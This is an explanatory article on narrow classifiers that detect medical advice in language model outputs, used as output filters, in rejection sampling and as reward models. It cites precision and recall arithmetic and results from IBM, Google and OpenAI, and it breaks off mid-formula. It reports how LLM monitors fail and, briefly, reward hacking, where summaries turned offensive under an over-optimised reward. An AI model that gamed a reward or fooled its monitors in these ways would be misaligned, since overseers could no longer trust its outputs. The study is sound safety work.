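# Narrow classifiers for language model behaviour, such as giving medical advice, used as output filters and as training signals

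## What a narrow classifier is and where it can be placed

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer people usefully. A classifier has a much smaller job, which is to take in a piece of text and return a score for whether it belongs to some category, such as spam.

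A narrow classifier scores a language model's responses for a single property, such as whether a response gives medical advice, and does nothing else. It may be a separate program or a small part added to the main model, which writes the responses that users see.

Medical advice is of practical concern to developers because, in much of the world, telling patients what they have and what to do about it is a regulated activity for licensed professionals. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text but must leave the advice to a doctor. The paper defines the advice that g-AMIE must withhold as any diagnosis tailored to the individual, and any treatment, medication, test, referral or lifestyle change recommended to fit that individual's needs. This definition includes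 "with your ulcer, switch to paracetamol" but not "ibuprofen can irritate the stomach".

To make a classifier, people usually collect thousands of texts, label each one as having the property or not, and adjust the classifier until its scores match the labels. This training doesn't include the written rule that the labellers followed, as OpenAI explained in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), so the classifier has to infer the rule from what the labelled texts have in common. A general language model can do the same job without special training if its prompt contains the definition and the text to judge. This is slower and costs more per response, but changing the definition only requires editing the prompt.

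The smallest classifiers are linear probes. While the main model writes, it computes a long list of numbers at every token, its internal activations. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. In the basic version that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sets out, the score for a text is the average of these sums:

score = (1/n) × Σⱼ (w · xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, w is the list of weights, and n is the number of tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a slightly different form, which adds a constant to the weighted sum and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. This gives a running probability at each token while the response is still being written. Since the main model has to compute its activations anyway, a probe adds almost no computation.

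### From a score to a yes or no

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a response counts as having the property. If one response scores 0.97 for medical advice and another scores 0.55, a threshold of 0.5 flags both, and a threshold of 0.95 flags only the first. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a machine learning course, warns against setting the threshold in the middle of the scale when the property is rare or when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

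A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. In an invented example of how people count them, the main model has written 100 responses, 10 of which give medical advice, and the classifier has scored them all.

| | Gives medical advice | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Classifier lets it through | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all responses that give advice before any filtering, 10 of 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of advice-giving responses that the classifier catches, 8 of 10, or 80%. The miss rate is the share of advice-giving responses that it misses, 2 of 10, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of the other responses that it flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that do give advice, 8 of 17, or about 47%.

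This classifier catches four fifths of the responses with advice and wrongly flags only a tenth of the rest, yet more than half of its flags are wrong. Responses without advice are so much more common that it wrongly flags 9 of those 90 and correctly flags 8 of the 10 with advice. If advice becomes rarer, precision falls even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same, because precision is calculated from both columns of the table and the other two are each calculated from one.

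Accuracy, the share of all responses that the classifier gets right, is a poor guide here. The classifier in the table is 89% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate. Google makes the same point with a property that occurs 1% of the time, where always answering "no" is 99% accurate but useless.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but tends to increase the other. A higher threshold gives fewer than 9 false alarms, but it also tends to give fewer than 8 catches. Reducing both kinds of mistake at once requires a better classifier.

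### Where a classifier can act

The earliest place to put a classifier is on the user's message, where it can stop a request before the main model uses compute on a response. This is imprecise for medical advice. The main model might respond to "My knee hurts, what's going on?" with a diagnosis, a general account of how knees work, or a question in return, and the message alone is not enough to predict which.

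An output filter scores the response, either once it is complete or as the tokens appear. It can misclassify answers whose meaning depends on the question. For example, "Yes, two is fine" is dosing advice if the user asked about tablets, but cooking advice if the user asked about eggs. A classifier that reads the message and the response together can tell these apart. Cunningham and colleagues call theirs an exchange classifier. It first scores the user's message alone, then scores the response in batches of tokens as it grows, always with the conversation so far as context.

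Developers can also use a classifier while the main model is still in training. They can run it over the training data to find examples with the property, then delete or rewrite them. Or they can use its score as a reward, so that the main model learns to produce responses that score well. In both cases the classifier is a training signal that changes the main model itself, whereas a filter only changes what gets through.

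A system can handle a flag on live traffic in several ways. The simplest is refusal. On ChatGPT, OpenAI typically warns the user about a possible breach of its rules or blocks the model from responding. Because a block can leave the user with no reply, most popular chatbots show a canned one, as Google notes in its guidance for developers. The system can also rewrite the response. In g-AMIE, a separate "guardrail agent", itself a prompted language model, screens every message to the patient and removes any advice it finds, with at most three attempts per turn to limit the patient's wait. The system can instead discard the response and draw new ones from the main model until the classifier accepts one, which is called rejection sampling. Finally, it can escalate to a larger model or to a person. In domains such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant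 content and a slower reasoning model to review it. OpenAI (2025) also describes human review alongside its real-time classifiers.

The number of false positives a developer can tolerate depends on what happens after a flag. If the flag triggers a refusal, each false positive denies a user a good answer. If it triggers a check by a better classifier, each false positive uses only a little more compute. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this difference in a two-stage design, where a classifier that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to one that needs more. That rate is tolerable for escalation but would be far too high for refusals.

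A narrow classifier used as a reward serves as the reward model in reinforcement learning. The main model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times. Responses that show little sign of medical advice get a high reward, so after enough training the main model should give little medical advice even with no filter running. The risk is that training raises the score in ways nobody wanted. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) recounts an example from work by Stiennon and colleagues on summarising Reddit posts, in which the summaries became repetitive and offensive when training optimised too hard for the reward model's score. The researchers added a penalty for straying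 too far from the text the model had started out imitating. This is usually done with a KL penalty, which grows as the main model's output distribution moves away from its starting point.

### A short history

The first chatbot filters targeted toxic language. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay less than a day after launch because of its racist and sexist tweets. The team running Amazon's Alexa Prize, a university competition for conversational bots, flagged responses for profanity, sexual content, violence and hate speech. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), from Facebook AI Research, reviewed this work and described what was by then the classic arrangement. A separate classifier checks both the user's messages and the chatbot's responses, and when it flags one, the chatbot gives a canned reply or abruptly changes the subject.

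Xu and colleagues wrote that, ideally, a chatbot would not need screening by an "independent classifier module". A separate classifier uses extra computing and makes an open model harder to share, and anyone who downloads the model can leave the classifier out. However, developers can improve a separate classifier on its own and plug in the new version. Xu and colleagues tried both using a classifier as a filter and training the chatbot on data that a classifier had cleaned or rewritten.

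"Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots" includes medical advice in its list of topics for a chatbot to avoid, because unsound advice can be dangerous. The other topics are politics, religion, drugs, sexual content and relationships. The paper's classifier detects medical advice as a topic, not the act of giving it. It was trained on Reddit posts labelled by forum, so a patient's question counted as "medical advice" just as much as a doctor's answer did. That is good enough for a chatbot that changes the subject whenever health comes up, but one that may discuss health without giving advice needs a classifier that detects the advice itself.

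In 2021 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned to use a classifier first as an output filter and then as a training signal. Buck Shlegeris described the plan in *Redwood Research's current project* (2021). The team would train a classifier on human labels to detect whether a story continuation describes someone getting injured, and resample continuations until one scored as safe enough. Because running a generator and a classifier repeatedly for each output takes a lot of compute, they would then train a single model to behave like the filtered system, probably by reinforcement learning with the classifier as reward model. They wanted human judges to prefer the filtered continuation to the unfiltered one about half the time, which would mean that filtering had caused almost no loss of quality.

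### Detecting advice is not improving it

A medical-advice classifier measures whether a response gives medical advice, not whether the advice is good. If it works as intended, a response that recommends a sensible dose and one that recommends a lethal dose both get a high score.

Getting a model to give good medical advice is a different problem, and it was Cotra's leading example in 2021, when she worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, probably enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. Yet its answers tended to read like those of a random internet user, because it had learned to imitate such text. Cotra wanted to know how people who understand less about illness than the model does could get it to give the best advice it can, and how they would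 know they had succeeded.

It is harder to label whether a treatment is right than whether a response recommends one to a particular person. To identify a recommendation, a labeller needs a definition and the conversation. Some cases are borderline, and Vedadi and colleagues used medical students as labellers, but the answer is in the conversation. To judge the treatment, the labeller has to know medicine, and if the model is better at medicine than the labeller, the labels will be wrong in ways that nobody notices. Cotra proposed studying this problem on tasks where the model is more capable than laypeople but less capable than experts. Researchers would look for ways to help the laypeople match the experts' judgements, and the experts would check the result.

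She also addressed the objection that researchers should focus on stopping models from doing certain bad things. She valued that work, but thought most of it does little for tasks that humans find hard to supervise. A narrow classifier for medical advice is an example of the work she was less excited about, but much of its appeal is that people can check whether it works.

In g-AMIE, a guardrail agent checks each message for advice during the interview. After the interview, the system drafts a diagnosis and a plan. A physician reviews them, corrects them where necessary and decides whether the patient should receive them.

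## Building a health-advice classifier, and whether a general model does as well

Anyone building a medical-advice classifier first has to decide what counts as advice, because any gap in the definition carries over into the labels and then into the filter.

### What counts as advice

The broadest definition of health advice is any talk of health, which is roughly what Facebook's 2020 chatbot filter learned from the names of Reddit forums. IBM's *Backprompting* (Cheng, Gentile and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, under which a text must explicitly recommend or suggest a course of action a person should take. The advice can be good or bad, and it need not be meant for anyone in particular. Google's definition for g-AMIE, its patient-interviewing system, requires advice to fit the individual, but it also covers a diagnosis without a recommendation.

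Four invented responses show where the definitions part ways:

| Response | Any talk of health | Recommends an action (IBM) | Tailored to the patient (g-AMIE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach." | Yes | No | No |
| "Adults with a fever should drink plenty of fluids." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "From what you describe, you have migraine." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "With your ulcer, switch to paracetamol." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

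IBM's definition covers the kind of guidance that a health ministry prints on posters but not a bare diagnosis, and Google's does the reverse. Even a perfect classifier would let through whatever its definition leaves out, so the right choice depends on why the developer wants a filter. A developer worried about practising medicine without a licence has to count diagnoses. A bank that doesn't want its chatbot telling customers what to do about their health should count the poster advice too.

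*SGM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025), a paper on building filters from written rules, states its medical-advice rule as an instruction to the main model. The model must not diagnose, prescribe or interpret medical data, and it must add disclaimers and encourage people to see a professional about anything beyond general wellness. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, expanded such rules into five-point rubrics. On the medical-advice rubric, a response that names a condition, prescribes a dose and carries no disclaimer scores 1, while general information with a clear disclaimer and strong encouragement to see a professional scores 5.

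This rubric uses one number to score both whether a response gives advice and whether it lacks a disclaimer. None of its five descriptions fits a precise dose followed by an excellent disclaimer, or a plain fact about ibuprofen with no disclaimer. The scorer has to improvise in these cases, and a classifier trained on the scores will learn some mixture of the two properties.

AI companies' usage policies might offer a better definition. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes an earlier OpenAI rule against using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a suitably licensed person is involved. Many users took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions, a rumour that Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* corrected. By June 2026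 OpenAI had changed the wording to bar people from building or offering AI tools that give others such advice without a professional's involvement. The new wording no longer gives medicine as an example, and it adds a ban on implying that the AI holds professional credentials.

Like Google's definition, both wordings depend on whether the advice is tailored, which a classifier can check from the conversation. But before anyone labels a text, the developer has to settle whether giving the advice requires a licence, which depends on local law, and whether a doctor is involved, which depends on how the service works.

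Raters can disagree even when the definition is careful. Vedadi and colleagues asked three medical students to rate 1,309 turns from 100 consultations on a five-point scale, from definitely not individualised advice to definitely individualised advice. The top rating required a named diagnosis, investigation or treatment plan. Agreement among the three was 80%. The researchers based their reference labels on the two students who agreed most, who gave matching ratings on over 90% of turns. This made the labels more consistent but left out some of the disagreement, so a classifier will tend to look more accurate when tested against them.

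### Turning human writing into chatbot answers

A classifier should be trained on the kind of text it will classify. For an output filter, that text is chatbot responses, and a developer has few or none before launch. Companies with large chat logs keep them private.

People wrote the texts in the public datasets of health advice. Cheng and colleagues had two of these datasets. Detecting-Health-Advice, drawn from the medical research literature, contains 10,848 texts, of which 2,747 give advice. HealthE contains 5,656, of which 3,400 give advice. The texts can differ from what a chatbot would say to someone with a sore throat. For example, one calls for continued surveillance of a drug-resistant bacterium to inform clinical decisions.

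Backprompting converts such texts into something closer to chatbot output. The name comes from backtranslation, a method in machine translation that also makes new training data by going backwards from existing text. It has five steps:

1. Take a labelled text from an existing dataset, the seed.
2. Show it to a language model and ask what question a user must have asked to get this text. Cheng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.
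3. Give the question, without the seed, to the same model and keep its answer, which can run to 250 tokens.
4. Sort the new answers by label with a provisional classifier trained on the human-written data. Within each label, group answers that the classifier represents with similar numbers, using a standard clustering algorithm called k-means.
5. Have a person label only the answer at the centre of each cluster, and copy that label to every other answer in the cluster.

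The last two steps are necessary because the seed's label may not fit the question and answer generated from it. In one of the paper's examples, a seed recommending that Georgian public health specialists prioritise certain measures for HIV patients becomes a question about what those specialists should prioritise. The new answer is a list of recommendations, so it is still advice. But the sentence about the drug-resistant bacterium becomes a question about the benefits of oral chemotherapy programmes, and the answer lists benefits without recommending anything.

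This kind of drift was common. All 2,747 seeds from Detecting-Health-Advice were advice, but only 496 of the new answers (18%) were labelled as advice. For HealthE, 1,847 of the 3,400 new answers (54%) were.

To check the copied labels, the researchers read two random answers from every cluster and found that 87.5% of the labels were right for Detecting-Health-Advice and 90% for HealthE. Those percentages and the paper's error counts are consistent with 40 checked answers per dataset, or 20 clusters each. Labelling by cluster therefore seems to have let a person label about 40 answers across both datasets instead of all 6,147.

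However, roughly one label in ten was wrong. In eight of the nine errors found, a text about health was labelled "advice" but contained no explicit advice. The classifier is supposed to learn to tell such texts from advice. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some dirty data makes the classifier more robust, since real chatbot output is messy too. That may be true for odd or garbled texts, but it is a weaker defence of wrong labels when nearly all the errors are of the same type.

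The classifier learns three labels: health advice, health content without advice, and general content. At deployment, the last two count as "no advice". Separating them during training teaches the classifier to distinguish text unrelated to health from text that discusses illness but recommends nothing.

Training then has two stages, starting from BART-Large, an existing language model with about 400 million parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). The first stage uses the two human-written health datasets plus 9,925 machine-written texts on general subjects, which the researchers made by running backprompting on online reviews and forum posts. The general texts are included because most of what a deployed filter processes has nothing to do with health, and a classifier trained without such text makes mistakes on it. The second stage uses only the 6,147 machine-written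 answers derived from advice seeds, of which 2,343 contain advice, 2,916 contain health content and 888 ended up on other subjects. This stage adapts the classifier to the way a language model writes about health.

In *Detecting sensitive medical responses in general purpose large language models*, Lopez-Martinez and Bafna (2025) addressed the shortage of data by generating synthetic user prompts. They ran these through a commercial model to find responses that needed a closer look, and investigated the language model Flan-T5 as a detector of unvetted medical advice. Starting from prompts gives control over what users ask. Backprompting has the advantage of starting from texts that already contain advice, but the drift figures show that it loses much of this advantage in the process.

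### The detector against GPT-4o

Cheng and colleagues tested their detector on HeAL, a benchmark that several of them had helped publish in 2024. It contains 402 texts, 241 with health advice and 161 without. They compared the detector with three general models, of which GPT-4o did best.

The paper gives accuracy, precision and recall but not the underlying counts, which can be calculated from these figures and the size of the benchmark. The detector's recall was 85.06%, so it caught 205 of the 241 texts with advice and missed 36. Its precision was 89.91%, so it flagged 228 texts in total, 23 of them wrongly. It correctly passed the remaining 138 texts without advice. That makes 343 correct answers (205 + 138) out of 402, or 85.32%, which matches the published accuracy. The same steps work for GPT-4o.

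| | IBM's detector | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, flagged | 205 | 225 |
| Advice, missed | 36 | 16 |
| No advice, flagged anyway | 23 | 58 |
| No advice, let through | 138 | 103 |
| Accuracy | 85.32% | 81.59% |
| Precision | 89.91% | 79.51% |
| Recall | 85.06% | 93.36% |
| False positive rate | 14.3% | 36.0% |

GPT-4o flagged more than a third of the texts that contained no advice, while the small detector flagged one in seven. But GPT-4o missed fewer than half as many pieces of advice as the detector did. Their overall accuracy differed by 15 texts out of 402, which the paper reports as statistically significant only at the 90% level, below the usual 95%.

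Cheng and colleagues argue that a large gap between precision and recall is undesirable in deployment, which counts against GPT-4o. Whether the gap is a problem depends on what happens after a flag. The 20 extra catches may well justify 35 extra false alarms if a better classifier or a doctor reviews each flag, but probably not if each flag triggers a refusal.

Each column also reflects only one way of drawing the line between advice and information. A different threshold would change where the detector draws it, and a different prompt could do the same for GPT-4o, so the published figures can't show whether a stricter GPT-4o would do better or worse than the detector.

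The paper's other results suggest that the two-stage training mattered more than the synthetic data alone. With ordinary training, BART-Large reached 81.34% accuracy on human-written texts, 82.09% on synthetic ones and 80.60% on a mix of both. With two-stage training, it reached 75.62% after the first stage and 85.32% after the second. Cheng and colleagues also report worse results when they swapped the roles of the advice and non-advice seeds, but all four figures for that test are identical to those for Llama-3-70B, one of the general models. This may be a copying error, so the test is best disregarded.

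HeAL is also very unlike real traffic. Sixty percent of its texts contain health advice, compared with only 8 of the 5,000 texts from IBM's production systems on which the researchers ran their detectors. Another 350 of those discussed health without giving advice, and the remaining 4,642 were about something else. The two-stage detector had a false positive rate of 2.86% on this data, while the version that had been through only the first stage had a rate of 0.70%. The researchers called the one-stage version their best performer on the production texts.

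The counts make that less clear. The two-stage detector's accuracy of 97.14% means 143 errors, and its false positive rate means 143 false alarms, so it must have caught all 8 pieces of advice. The one-stage detector made 38 errors, of which 35 were false alarms, so it missed 3 of the 8. Its low false positive rate came partly from overlooking advice. Eight examples are too few to estimate either detector's recall well. A detector that catches 85% of advice, as on HeAL, would catch all 8 about a quarter of the time by chance.

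The two-stage detector's false positive rate fell from 14% on HeAL to under 3% in production, but over nine tenths of the production texts had nothing to do with health and were presumably easy to dismiss. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that the detector had become better at telling information from advice. On the 350 health texts, the rate could have been as high as 41%, if all 143 false positives fell among them. For a chatbot that people mainly ask about health, the HeAL rate is likely to be the better estimate.

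General models have improved greatly since GPT-4o was released in 2024. Its false positive rate on HeAL applies only to that model, with whatever instructions it received, and is no reason to think that a current model would flag a third of harmless health information.

### Giving a general model the written rule

For g-AMIE's guardrail agent, Vedadi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast general model, their definition of individualised advice and 11 labelled turns as examples, five with advice and six without. The model was 95.96% accurate on the other turns that the medical students had rated.

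This is far above GPT-4o's 81.59% on HeAL, but the two numbers measure different things. The g-AMIE texts are single turns of a consultation, and many are presumably questions to the patient, which are easy to classify. The reference labels come from the students who agreed most. The researchers had also tuned the prompt on dialogues from this same set, which may account for some of the accuracy. Still, the result shows that a model given a written definition and a handful of examples can do well at classifying a property that Vedadi and colleagues call ambiguous.

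Fatehkia and colleagues directly compared prompting with training and found that training worked much better. They wrote 17 rules, including the one on medical advice, and several language models wrote user prompts for each rule. Ordinary models then wrote responses that complied, and "uncensored" models, which lack safety training, wrote responses that broke the rule. Three models, two of which had also written prompts and compliant responses, scored every response against the rubric, and the average score became the label. The researchers trained two small models on these labels, with 435 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

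The outcome measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the property gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. AUC covers every possible threshold, so it can compare systems that use different ones. Averaged over the rules, the trained filters reached 0.98 and 0.99. Seven prompted open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, reached between 0.82 and 0.92.

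The comparison favoured the small filters. The same three judges labelled both the training and test data, so the filters had learned to predict those labels, including the judges' quirks. The judges also saw the user's prompt and the full rubric, whereas the prompted models saw only the response and a short statement of the rule. Two of the judges, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-2-27B, were also tested as prompted models, and with the short prompt they scored only 0.91 and 0.92 against labels they had helped to set. Much of the gap may therefore come from the prompted models not having the full rubric.

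They also found that nearly all the prompted models did much worse when they had to judge all 17 rules in a single prompt. Llama-3-70B, for example, fell from 0.84 to 0.71. A general model is evidently more reliable when it judges one rule at a time. The trained filters scored all 17 rules at once without doing any worse.

A developer can also use a general model that has had extra training in reading policies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025 in versions of about 20 and 120 billion parameters, takes a policy and a text, reasons about them in writing, and gives a label. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests both versions by giving them several policies at once and counting a text as correct only if the model matches the reference labels on every policy. The larger version got 46.3% of texts right and the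 model it was trained from got 32.5%, so the extra training added about 14 points. GPT-5 with reasoning, a much stronger model in general, got 43.2%. OpenAI gives no separate result for medical advice.

OpenAI has seen classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples outperform gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning directly from a policy, and it suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the time for complex risks. It gives no figures for this comparison. But the result is unfavourable to the product OpenAI was releasing, so it is more persuasive than a developer's claim that its own system performed best.

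OpenAI said in the announcement that reading a policy works especially well when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, when a developer has too few examples to train on, and when speed matters less than a good label with an explanation. Medical advice only partly fits. It is nuanced, but it isn't new, developers can generate examples, and a user waiting for a reply will notice a slow filter.

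### Training a general model on a different task

A middle option between prompting a general model and building a dedicated classifier is to train a general model on several classification tasks, each with its own written rule, in the hope that it becomes a better classifier overall. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, was an early example. After training on one set of harm criteria, it could also apply criteria it had not seen.

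Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested how far this kind of transfer goes and where it breaks. They worked with Qwen3, a family of open models, in sizes of 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a rule and a transcript and told the model to answer only "1" or "0". The score was the probability of a "1" as a share of the two permitted answers:

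score = P(1) / (P(1) + P(0))

During training, this one-token answer was the only thing that counted. The model's reasoning and writing received no direct training at all.

The four training tasks were deliberately varied. The first was to detect whether a user was seeking help with a cyberattack or similar harm, using 50,000 synthetic conversations. The second was the same task for chemical weapons, using another 50,000. The third, an unrelated task, was to classify 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative. The fourth used transcripts of AI agents doing technical work, and in some of these the agent took a dangerous action that nobody had requested. The main test used agent transcripts from two environments not used in training.

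Training on agent transcripts helped most, but a model trained only on cyber harm improved 75% as much. Cyber harm was the most similar task and transferred best, while some other training sets produced no transfer. Cyber data also helped when some agent transcripts were available, and performance was still rising when cyber examples outnumbered transcripts by 14 to 1. Rewording the rule, or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of "1" and "0", didn't change the trained model's performance.

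Two failures arise because the model learns the rule from the training examples and neglects the one in the prompt. Martin and Roger call the first "overflowing". A model trained to answer whether a text was a cyberattack became a general harm detector, flagging chemical harms and misinformation too, although the prompt still asked only about cyberattacks.

They call the other "sticking". After training the model on harmful and harmless cyber conversations, the researchers showed it more of these conversations and asked a new question, whether the user was French. The model kept answering yes for the harmful ones, although it had answered this question correctly before training.

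Martin and Roger addressed both failures by training the model further on ordinary instruction-following examples. The order of training mattered because a classification example contributes one token and a typical instruction example about 4,000. In a shuffled mixture, the 3,000 classification tokens had little effect among 800 million others. When all the classification training came before the instruction training, both failures largely went away, with only a small loss on the original task.

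None of their tasks was medical, and nearly all of the experiments used a single model family, but the failures have obvious counterparts for medical advice. An overflowing classifier would flag general health information, or perhaps legal advice, because its training examples did not show where the rule stops applying. Sticking is a more awkward problem. A developer who moves from IBM's definition to Google's is asking a new question about the same kind of text, and in that situation Martin and Roger's model kept answering the old question. The developer would need to test the new rule on cases where the two definitions disagree, such as a bare diagnosis, since a test on clear-cut advice would not reveal the problem.

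### Labels, compute and changes of policy

Prompting a general model requires the fewest labels, but developers still need some to test the filter. Google's prompt contained 11 examples, but Vedadi and colleagues needed three people to rate 1,309 turns to find out whether it worked. Without this step, a developer doesn't know the filter's miss rate. OpenAI's experience suggests that a dedicated classifier needs tens of thousands of good labels. IBM needed only about 40 new human labels for its health texts because two public datasets already supplied more than 16,000.

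Language models can also do the labelling. Fatehkia and colleagues used no human labels in the 38,902 training examples for their medical-advice rule, half of which were Arabic translations of the other half. Martin and Roger had a model label transcripts after reasoning at length, trained the same model on those labels to give one-token answers, and repeated the cycle five times. The final model came close to one trained on the true labels. If the labelling model misinterprets the rule, the classifier may learn the same mistake, and a test set labelled by the same model, like the one in *SGM*, will not reveal it.

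Training a small classifier takes little compute by the standards of the field. IBM's experiments typically took less than half a day, and the method runs on a single graphics processor of a type from 2017. Fatehkia and colleagues trained filters covering all 17 rules on one newer processor, taking 12 hours for the smaller filter and 44 for the larger. Running a filter takes more compute than training it, because it has to check every response. Llama-3-70B has about 175 times as many parameters as IBM's detector and was less accurate on HeAL. A model that reasons before it answers also has to write that reasoning each time. To reduce the delay, OpenAI in some cases runs its reasoning classifier in the background while the user reads the response, and can step in if the classifier finds something unsafe. That is acceptable for some content, but the user may read an unsafe dose before the classifier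 finishes.

A prompt is clearly easier to update when the policy changes. Someone can edit the definition, correct the test set's labels, rerun the test and deploy the new version the same day. The *SGM* pipeline needs a new rule, new data and another day or two of training.

If a developer using backprompting switches from IBM's definition to Google's, they can keep the generated texts, but relabelling only the cluster centres may give wrong labels, because the clusters come from a classifier trained on IBM's definition. Under that definition, a bare diagnosis and a fact about ibuprofen are both health content, so they may be in the same cluster. Google's definition separates them, so a single label for the cluster would be wrong for one of them. The developer would have to go through the texts one by one or first train a new provisional classifier, which requires human labels under the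 new definition.

A prompted general model is the sensible place to start for a developer who is still arguing with lawyers and doctors about what counts as advice. It is easy to correct, and the disputed cases it turns up help to sharpen the definition. A small trained classifier makes more sense once the definition is settled and traffic is high enough that running a large model on every response is expensive. By then the prompted model will have produced plenty of labels to train the classifier on, and people should check the ones near the boundary.

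## What arithmetic and theory predict for filtering and for training

On the HeAL benchmark, IBM's detector flagged about 85% of the texts that contained health advice and 14.3% of those that didn't. These rates, combined with how often the main model gives health advice, are enough to estimate what the detector would do as an output filter. Its effect as a training signal is harder to predict, because training changes the responses it has to score.

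### How many flags are right

Suppose the main model writes 10,000 responses and one in fifty, or 200, gives advice. The detector flags 170 of those 200 and about 1,401 of the other 9,800. Only 170 of the 1,571 flagged responses, or 11%, give advice.

In symbols, let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The detector correctly flags a share pr of all responses and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)f, so

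precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The formula is easier to use when written in odds. Before the detector runs, the odds that a response contains advice are 1 to 49. A flag multiplies them by r/f, which is 0.85/0.143 or about 6, so they become roughly 6 to 49. For half of the flags to be right, r/f would have to be 49, which at the same recall requires a false positive rate of 1.7%.

Much stronger models have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, estimates that if 2% of entries were bad, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad entries, but an even smaller share of their flags would be correct. Changing the base rate changes each tool's precision but not how the tools rank by precision, which depends only on the ratio of recall to false-positive rate (r/f).

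Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in deployment unless the base rates match. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this with a detector that scanned the prices of stock-index futures for scheduled economic announcements. Every flag was right on dates that always had an announcement, but 18% were right on a set of days where about one in ten had one. Averaging the detector's precision on the two sets with frequent announcements would have given a prediction of 95.5% for the last set, while the formula gives 17.7%.

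The formula still needs a recall and a false positive rate that fit the new data. Huang and colleagues' counts imply a recall of 90% where announcements were certain and about 66% where they were rare.

Advice was much rarer than one in fifty in IBM's production texts, and 8 of the detector's 151 flags (5%) were correct. The false positive rate was lower on these texts than on HeAL. With the error rates from HeAL, under 1% of the flags would have been correct.

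### What rejection sampling leaves behind

Precision describes the responses that a filter stops. A developer usually cares more about the ones that get through.

Write m for the miss rate, 1 − r. On each draw from the main model, the probability of a response that contains advice and gets through is pm. The probability of one that contains no advice and gets through is (1 − p)(1 − f). Together they make up the acceptance probability, A:

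A = pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)

After a rejection the system draws again, with the same probabilities as before. Rejections delay the result but don't change the balance between the two kinds of accepted response, so the share of accepted responses that contain advice is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

In the example, pm is 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003 and (1 − p)(1 − f) is 0.98 × 0.857 = 0.840, so the share is 0.003/0.843, or 0.36%. Filtering reduces advice from one response in 50 to about one in 280.

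Each draft is accepted with probability A, so it takes 1/A drafts on average to get an accepted one, which is 1.19 here. Nearly 90% of the discarded drafts contained no advice.

| Base rate | Flags that are right | Advice among accepted responses | Draws per accepted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (IBM's production texts) | 0.9% | 0.03% | 1.17 |
| 2% | 11% | 0.36% | 1.19 |
| 8% | 34% | 1.5% | 1.25 |
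| 60% (HeAL) | 90% | 21% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 98% | 61% | 4.5 |

When the main model gives advice 90% of the time and the detector catches 85% of it on every draw, most accepted responses contain advice. Each rejection leads to another draw, which may contain advice that the detector misses.

This matters even for a model with a low average base rate, because the rate varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the main model gives advice 80% of the time on one prompt in forty and never on the rest, so the overall base rate is still 2%. Because the system redraws from the same prompt, 41% of accepted responses to the risky prompts contain advice. That is 1.0% of all responses, nearly three times what the formula gives for the average base rate. Showing a canned reply instead of redrawing would leave advice in 0.3% of responses, however the 2% is spread across prompts.

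Averages are just as misleading in mathematics. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a small Llama model solves problems from one benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) accounts for such differences by using separate rejection probabilities for easy and hard tasks. A developer can likewise apply the formula to each type of prompt and average the results.

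Real systems also limit the number of draws. In the notation used here, Iyengar's formula for the chance of ending up with an accepted response that contains no advice, after at most N draws, is

((1 − p)(1 − f) / A) × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

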